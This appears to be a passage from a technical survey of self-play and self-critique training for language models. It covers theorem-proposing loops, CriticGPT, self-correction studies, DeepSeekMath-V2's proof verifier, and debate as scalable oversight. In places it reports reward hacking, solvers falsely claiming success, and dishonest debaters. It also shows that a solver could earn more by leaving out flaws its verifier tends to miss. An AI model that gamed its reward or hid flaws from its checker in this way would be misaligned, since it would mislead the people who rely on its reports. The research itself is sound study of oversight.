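The reward is 0 if the solver never succeeds, if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch, or if the Guide scores its complexity at 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. If the theorem is not among the easiest 30%, the proposer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The proposer would earn nothing for the same theorem with several unrelated alternatives in its conclusion.

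Copying was a problem in *CompassPlay*, but in Bailey and colleagues' method the proposer usually earns 0 for an exact copy. It is shown only theorems that the solver has not yet proved, so the solver usually fails every attempt at the copy.

With the Guide, "or" stayed about as rare as in the targets. The effect on the solver was smaller. Curves fitted to the results suggest that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the fits vary by about 1.1 points. Still, the solver trained with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

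Even the proposer that drifted was more useful than a frozen one, whose theorems the solver soon mastered. The drift was a much milder failure than the collapse Pu and colleagues saw. With Lean checking the proofs, a wrong proof never earned a reward, so bad theorems wasted effort but didn't teach the solver anything false.

Showing the proposer a target mattered more than the Guide did. Without a target or a Guide, the proposer wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

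The solver can also stall the loop. When the researchers trained it with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO, its attempts at a given theorem became nearly identical, so it proved the theorem either every time or never. This left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from.

After about 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could prove in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model because it had trained on these theorems and made well over a thousand attempts at each. A better sign of progress is that it proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though its run was also longer.

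### What a proof checker cannot settle

A proof checker establishes that a program or proof matches a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. One specification in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, for a function that finds the largest number in a list, requires that no number in the list be larger than the output and that the output appear in the list. If a proposer omitted the second requirement, Verus would correctly accept a program that always returned the largest integer its Rust type can store, and the solver would learn to ignore its input.

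Contradictory conditions cause a similar problem. If a specification accepts only numbers that are both above 5 and below 3, every program meets it, because there is no valid input on which a program could fail. The method checks new specifications before using them, but this check ignores the function body, so it can catch a specification that Verus cannot read but not one that no input satisfies.

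Translation from ordinary language adds further errors. Bailey and colleagues took their targets from a collection that software had translated into Lean, and some of the translations were impossible to prove. They used GPT-5 mini to help filter these out, and it removed about a third of the last 5,000 candidates. They instructed it to treat a theorem with contradictory premises as solvable, which is logically correct, but this meant the filter could keep theorems that are true only because their premises contradict each other. It could also keep true theorems that differ from the original problem.

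People supplied much of the judgment here about which theorems are worth proving. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the proposed theorems, and wrote the Guide's scoring rules to penalize those flaws. They expect that harder problems will need a Guide that learns which theorems help. Proofs in ordinary language avoid translation errors, but then a model has to judge the proofs as well.

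## Whether a model can find its own mistakes

No one can test a summary, a piece of advice or a proof in ordinary language by running it, so a critic may have to check it instead. The critic is usually the model that wrote the answer or a closely related one, so the method depends on a model's ability to find faults in its own work. Researchers first tried using critics to help human reviewers, then began training models on the models' own verdicts.

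### Flaws a model recognizes but does not explain

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to summarize one aspect of a passage and to criticize summaries. In one example, a summary gives a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a quiet king. According to the critique, the story is set in a video game, since the king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve".

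Reviewers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw to mislead readers, reviewers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. Reviewers don't seem to have been accepting bad critiques, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without them.

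The researchers then compared the model's ability to produce a good answer, recognize a flawed one and explain the flaw. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers measured each ability with a different way of choosing between them. For production, they chose at random. For recognition, the model chose the answer it thought less likely to be flawed. For explanation, the model criticized both answers, people rated how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers chose the answer with the milder criticism.

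On summaries, a model's direct judgments of quality picked better answers than its written critiques did, and larger models did not narrow the gap. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques. The same gap appeared on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers also point out that a model might recognize a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is poor without noticing a specific flaw.

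### Critique, revise and compare

Chatbots usually learn manners from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *preference model* learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced people's judgments about harm with a model's. The "constitution" is a set of short written principles, 16 for each stage of training:

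1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful advice. Asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The model criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle. Here it notes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the problem. Steps 2 and 3 happen four times for each prompt.
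4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model estimates which one fits a principle better.
6. A preference model learns from these estimates and from people's choices about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then uses its score as the reward, which makes this RLAIF.

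Human raters judged the final model less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. Part of its lead may come from how the raters were instructed. They were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal, whereas the older human labels had often rewarded evasive answers.

Bai and colleagues found that the model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a rewrite made no noticeable difference to harmlessness. A model can apparently remove harmful content without first identifying what is wrong with it, but it may not be able to fix a faulty proof that way.

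Training for too long also produced a form of reward hacking. The model became overly harsh or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### A model that marks its own answers

The preference model in Constitutional AI stays frozen while the solver trains, so it cannot improve along with the solver. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both solver and judge and updated it in rounds. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they had filtered to agree with human rankings. Each round then worked as follows:

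1. A separate, frozen model writes new requests.
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and the system averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. If the four answers average 3.3, 4.0, 2.7 and 4.3, the pair is the 4.3 and the 2.7. The system discards pairs with equal scores.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated version begins the next round.

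With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the self-scored training to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in mathematics as a general weakness of such methods.

The scoring instructions may be part of the reason. They give points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none explicitly for correctness. A fluent wrong solution could therefore score well, especially if the judge would make the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

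### Critics trained on planted bugs

A self-scoring model never learns whether its scores were right. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, learned from programs that contained known bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program ChatGPT has written and explains it in a note. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
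2. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the altered program, along with the note.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors who knew where the bug was agreed more often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

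In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. Its program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT identified that files in a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, would also pass. It also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task did not require anything else.

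CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes per review. On ChatGPT's own bugs, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons. But it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Training made these false alarms less common than in ChatGPT's critiques, but McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate "quite high".

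Catching more bugs generally meant inventing more too. The system wrote 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *c* × number of passages criticized

When CriticGPT is set to favor longer critiques, it finds more real bugs but also invents more. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that invented bugs sometimes led reviewers to make labeling mistakes.

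False alarms would matter more if the critic's verdict were the reward, because a solver would learn to avoid whatever the critic flags. DeepSeekMath-V2, covered in the next section, uses a second critic to check the first.

An early version of the critic did not significantly help reviewers judge solutions to hard contest problems. Reviewers saw one program that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. The researchers suspect the critic didn't help because they had sampled many programs to find these pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

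They also found a case where explanation did better than recognition. They had trained separate models only to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest of these was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A critique and a yes-or-no verdict can each reveal things the other misses, so neither fully measures what a model can detect.

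### How a second look can make answers worse

A critic is useful to a solver working alone only if the solver's revised answers are better than its first ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and try again, with no outside information. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA:

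| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday life | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday life | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Earlier studies reported gains from the same procedure, but they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics rose to 97.5%.

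The problem is partly arithmetic. If a model's first answers have accuracy *a*, and its review fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, the new accuracy is

*a* + *f*(1 − *a*) − *ha*

Reviewing improves accuracy only if *f*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes, *h* is the share of right answers it spoils, and *a* is the accuracy before review. The required ratio rises with the solver's accuracy. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, it is about 21, so a review that spoils 1% of right answers has to fix more than 21% of the wrong ones.

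The wording of the request also mattered. In some prompts, the researchers told the model to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. When they simply asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its mathematics score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. Later models such as R1-Zero learned to recheck their work during RLVR, so these results apply to older models without such training and do not set a permanent limit.

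Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer each question, read one another's answers and answer again. Researchers call this "multi-agent debate", although the copies have no assigned sides and no judge picks a winner. After two rounds of exchange, or nine answers in total, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers. With six answers each, the exchange scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3%. The exchange did beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but it seems to have worked mostly as a form of voting that takes more computation than a simple vote.

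### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed that self-correction improves with the right training. They first tried simpler methods on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using competition mathematics problems. The last two columns show the share of all problems on which the second attempt changed the outcome:

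| Fine-tuning data | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training only on successful corrections, as in STaR, gave the model no examples of leaving a right answer alone. Adding pairs of right answers to the other method's training data made the model stop correcting anything. Fixed examples cause another problem because they contain the original model's mistakes. A model trained on them got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

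Throughout training, the SCoRe method samples new attempts from the model and checks them against known answers. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so the model cannot succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improving between them.

In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

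Before SCoRe training, the model's second attempt was 11.2 points worse than its first, and after training it was 4.4 points better. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points of improvement. The other 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar training to exchanges between copies of a model. In its method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The system picks one solution that reached the most common answer and one that reached the second most common, puts them in random order, and prompts the model to consider both and answer again. A verifier with the known answer rewards both the original and the new attempts.

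In the test, five copies answered each problem, read all five answers, answered again and voted. The table gives the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Vote before the exchange | Vote after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning | 56.7% | 61.6% |

The exchange helped after the new training but not after ordinary training. However, the vote after the exchange used ten answers per problem and the vote before it used five, so the comparison does not overturn Huang and colleagues' result at equal compute. Without the exchange, a vote among 32 answers from the newly trained model (four on the easiest set) averaged 65.0%. The new method also generates twice as many answers in training, which could explain some of its gain.

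Both training methods needed known answers to teach the model which revisions were right, though they can prepare a critic to work on problems without known answers.

### When solver and critic share a blind spot

If a model misunderstands a concept, it will probably make errors as a solver that it then accepts as a critic. Suppose a solver gives 100 wrong answers, 80 from careless slips and 20 from misunderstandings, and its critic catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings. The critic removes most of the errors, leaving 8 slips and 18 misunderstandings. Misunderstandings now make up 69% of the remaining errors, up from 20%, and training on the accepted answers would reinforce them.

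Adding more copies does not solve this. Liu and colleagues show that their bound on the error of a vote among *N* copies is the same as for a smaller number of independent voters,

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how strongly the copies' answers are correlated. If ρ is 0.5, five copies are worth about 1.7 independent voters, and no number of copies is worth more than two. Reading one another's answers makes the copies more alike, which raises ρ. This may be why accuracy on most of their tests rose in the early rounds of an exchange and then fell.

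Two recent experiments described earlier also suggest that models have trouble finding their own mistakes. R-Zero's labels were worse when one model both wrote and answered the questions, and the models that Davidson and colleagues trained on changed facts still accepted the outdated answers.

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) examines code review in everyday programming, where the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Of the reviewer's comments on code written by OpenAI's Codex, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human code. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human code than in the model's code. Its performance also fell more on the model's code when its computing budget was cut.

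Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The differences are modest, and the model's code may contain bugs that are harder to find. But the test could also understate the problem. Its known bugs came from comments that an earlier review model made and people confirmed, so the test could not include a bug that both models overlook.

GPT-5 reviewed code better when it had evidence from outside the model. When it could read the whole project and run the code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

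## How DeepSeekMath-V2 turns critique into a reward for proofs

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Training on final answers would reward this as much as a valid calculation, because the automatic verifier doesn't check the reasoning. Many theorems also have no final answer to compare. For example, a proof that there are infinitely many primes has to be judged by its steps.

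Formal proof checkers solve this problem for proofs written in a formal language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, worked on proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They trained a model to find faults in proofs and used its scores as the reward for proof writing. They note that models trained only on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws.

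### Learning to grade proofs

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians graded a random selection. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap scored 0.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, then lists any faults and gives a score. At first, its reward in training was

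1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

This reward does not depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and an expert scores the proof 0. The verifier could miss this error, object to a correct step instead, and still earn the full reward by scoring the proof 0. A solver that relied on this critique would try to repair the wrong step.

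Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts rated some of the verifier's critiques, and another model learned to predict their ratings. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it lists are invented, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if they are all real and the score fits them. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so a correct score supported only by invented faults now earns nothing.

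The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The same model supplied both the ratings and the training reward, so some of the rise may have come from the verifier learning what that model accepts.

Meta-verification also checks only the faults a critique mentions. The researchers instructed the model to treat a critique that finds no faults as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious errors. Only the score part of the reward penalizes a verifier for missing a fault.

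### Rewarding the solver for admitting a flaw

The simplest reward for the solver is the verifier's score. But when Shao and colleagues asked a solver to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. The solver could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out the flaws, so the main problem was that it did not check its own work strictly enough.

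The researchers gave the solver the verifier's grading rules and made self-assessment part of its reward. In the prompt, they describe a wrong proof presented as correct as the worst possible response, and add: "You CAN'T cheat!" The reward for a correctly formatted response is

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the solver's own score, and *m* is the meta-verification rating of the solver's assessment.

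Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw and the verifier scores it 0. A solver that defends the proof and gives itself 1 earns nothing. A solver that identifies the flaw and gives itself 0 earns 0.24. The table compares this with other cases:

| Proof | Solver's assessment | *s* | *s*′ | *m* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Finds no fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | Invents a minor fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 |
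| Minor error | Admits it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor error | Claims success | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Admits it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Claims success | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the two cases of false success, *m* is 1 because the assessment lists no faults, so the solver loses reward only through the difference between its score and the verifier's. Admitting a flaw always earns less than fixing it, so the solver does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

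The self-assessment part can have a large effect on hard problems, because the solver learns nothing under GRPO when all the rewards in a group are equal. If all eight proofs in a group had fatal flaws, a reward based only on proof quality would be 0 for each. With the self-assessment part, the solver can still learn from the group if it reports the flaws in two of the proofs and claims the other six are correct.

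The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, however, which is not always the same as honesty. Suppose the solver recognizes a fatal flaw that the verifier catches with probability *q*, and the verifier scores the proof 1 if it misses the flaw. On average, admitting the flaw earns 0.24*q* + 0.76(1 − *q*), and claiming success earns 1 − *q*, so admitting it earns more only if *q* is above one half. A solver that learned which flaws the verifier usually misses would earn more by leaving them out of its assessment.

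### Labeling harder proofs without experts

As the solver improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier needs new training examples. Expert grading also gets slower as the problems get harder, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the system runs several meta-verification checks. The analysis counts only if most of them confirm its findings.
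3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no analysis finds a real fault, the label is 1. The system discards all other proofs or sends them to experts.

Extra computation helps because one of many analyses may catch a fault that the verifier usually misses. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching a fault, at least one of 64 independent analyses will catch it 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 1%, this falls to 47%. If the verifier cannot recognize a fault, more analyses will not catch it, and the flawed proof will enter the training data labeled as correct.

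The automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figures. The system still depended on experts to grade the first proofs and rate the first critiques, and people wrote the problems and the grading rules.

Each round trains the verifier first and then starts the solver from it. The next verifier starts from a model that can both verify and solve. The verifier is therefore closely related to the solver and keeps training, as self-play requires, but it is rewarded for accuracy rather than for defeating the solver.

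### Contest results and repeated checking

For the hardest problems, the trained model searches for a proof by writing 64 candidates and analyzing each one 64 times. It then selects eight analyses for each of the 64 best proofs, favoring those that found faults, and writes one revised proof from each analysis. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

Human experts graded the results. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for high school students, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. According to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, it scored 99.0% on the basic half of IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark of olympiad problems,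 and 61.9% on the advanced half.

On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, Shao and colleagues also tested a procedure that uses less compute. The solver wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it, stopping when it gave the proof full marks or reached a limit on attempts. Average scores rose substantially as the limit increased from one to eight. The proofs that the solver rated highest also scored well above average, so its self-assessments helped distinguish better proofs from worse ones. However, DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier gave these scores, so some of the gain could come from proofs that suit the verifier better without being more correct.

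A model from the Chinese company RedNote later earned a perfect score at the 2026 IMO, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. NVIDIA's entry, which took its search method and most of its reward from DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, removed self-assessment from the reward and trained the solver on proof scores alone. A model can evidently reach gold-medal level without the self-assessment reward, though they do not report a direct comparison.

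### A critic that has to name one fault

*RLAC* (2025), from the same month as DeepSeekMath-V2, has the critic compete directly with the solver. It covers tasks whose answers must meet many requirements, such as a biography in which every claim should be true. The critic names the requirement that the answer is most likely to break, and a *validator* outside the game checks whether the answer meets it. If it doesn't, the critic earns 1 and the solver 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed.

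In principle, checking one requirement can be enough. Let *R*(*c*) be 1 if the answer meets requirement *c* and 0 if it does not. The answer is fully correct exactly when the smallest *R*(*c*) is 1, so if a critic always found a broken requirement when there was one, no other checks would be needed. A real critic sometimes picks a requirement that the answer meets and misses one that it breaks.

For biographies, the validator first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cites, which stops the critic from earning a reward with a claim it made up. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the critic writes a test input, and the validator compares the solver's output with that of a reference program.

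With Qwen3-8B as both solver and critic, the share of correct claims in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many checks. On coding benchmarks, RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 50.8% to 53.2%. Training on the dataset's full tests reached 52.3% and used about 40 times as many test runs.

The critic has to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the solver soon found ways around its habits, and about 81% of the claims the critic flagged were true, compared with about 60% by round 16 for a critic that kept training. The solver trained against the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct claims, but it did this by writing fewer claims. In the coding experiments, the frozen critic's tests became small variations on earlier ones.

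Reliable checking mattered even more. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, training made the model's biographies slightly less accurate. A proof in ordinary language cannot be checked against Wikipedia or a reference program. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead uses meta-verification, in which a model's judgment serves as the check.

### How reliable proof verifiers are

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested models on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had marked each proof as valid or invalid and explained its errors. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's reasons were also sound:

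| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best of these models missed more than a quarter of the invalid proofs, and many correct rejections rested on poor reasons, a weakness that meta-verification is meant to fix. The benchmark is weighted toward plausible proofs on which repeated checks had disagreed, so error rates on ordinary proofs should be lower. Newer models may also do better.

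GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for trivial reasons, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. It missed gaps in reasoning and structure that it seldom left in its own proofs. Models that were better at writing proofs also tended to be better at rejecting bad ones, but proof-writing skill was only weakly related to overall accuracy as a verifier.

Giving a proof partial credit is also difficult. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and compared the grades that experts and models gave them on a scale from 0 to 7. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. DeepSeekMath-V2's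 verifier also grades without a reference solution or a marking scheme, but it only has to choose among three grades.

A grader that gives every proof the same number of extra points does no harm in training, because GRPO's credits stay the same, but errors that favor some proofs over others remain a problem. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, therefore compared possible graders by the credits they would produce.

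### Why one objection should be enough

A majority vote is a poor way to combine several checks of a proof, because most of them may miss the same fault. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding it. With eight independent checks, requiring all eight to accept the proof will catch the fault 94% of the time, while a majority vote will catch it only about 6% of the time. Requiring all eight to accept also rejects more valid proofs. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of them, about 15% will fail.

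In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that majority voting barely improved GPT-5 mini's verdicts, while rejecting a proof if any check reported an error improved them steadily as the number of checks grew. Their best version checks the whole proof first, then its halves and quarters.

This method rejected some proofs that human graders had marked correct. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 such rejections by GPT-5 mini and found that ten of the proofs contained serious errors the graders had missed. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A single objection is therefore a good reason to reject a proof only if the verifier rarely invents faults.

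Kong and colleagues used the same rule with a verifier they trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. Requiring eight acceptances instead of one raised the share of invalid proofs the verifier rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the verifier's misses had been independent, eight checks would have caught almost every invalid proof. The remaining 15% passed all eight, so the verifier was repeatedly missing the same faults.

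NVIDIA's IMO system used eight judgments from each of two models. Moshkov and colleagues tested different acceptance rules on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were right:

| Judgments that must accept | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

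The strict rule suits a search, where accepting a wrong proof ends work on the problem but rejecting a correct one only delays the solution. As a training reward, the same rule would give most of these correct proofs no credit.

Verifiers can unanimously accept a flawed proof. One proof that passed all 16 judgments relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. A third NVIDIA model also gave it full marks in all eight of its judgments. The jury caught this error, but at the IMO both the jury and NVIDIA's verifiers overestimated the system's total by about two points because they gave too much credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave those proofs one point each.

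## Debate trained by self-play on reading comprehension

The verifiers in the last section had to find the faults in a proof themselves. In debate, two models point out the faults in each other's arguments, and a judge decides which has the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* so that people could supervise AI on questions too hard for them to judge alone, a problem researchers call *scalable oversight*. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy whose science the reader does not understand.

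### The debate game

In debate, two copies of a model receive the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so it suits self-play.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. The first debater answers Alaska and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and wins if the first has no good reply. Each debater attacks only the point that matters most at that moment, so the debate never covers beaches or hotels.

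Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy and self-play should lead both debaters to it. After training, the model could answer questions without a debate. But the claim might hold only for some questions and judges. For example, a judge might reject a sound argument because it contradicts something they already believe.

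The paper compares debate to Go. A novice cannot tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from it and count the score at the end. A single game between strong players is evidence about the move, even though the move's value depends on every game that could follow.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick calculations can solve easy problems alone and can check someone else's solution to a Sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

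Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The debater has to give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of these must be false for the total to come to seven. The opponent picks a false one, and the debater has to split that range in turn:

| Range in dispute | Actual primes | Claimed primes |
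|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge can now catch the lie without counting the primes, just by noticing that 15 is 3 × 5. Four splits were enough for 16 numbers, and 30 would be enough for a billion.

This argument is only an analogy for real debates, since it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. The researchers also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. The debaters saw the whole image, and each argued for a different digit by choosing three of the judge's six pixels. The debaters were untrained and chose pixels with the kind of tree search AlphaZero uses.

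With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With pixels chosen by the debaters, it sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. That rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance and could change its claim during the debate.

### Arguments too long to check

Real debates are less orderly than the prime-counting game, in which the honest debater always knows which half contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe debates about physics puzzles in which dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also examine free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

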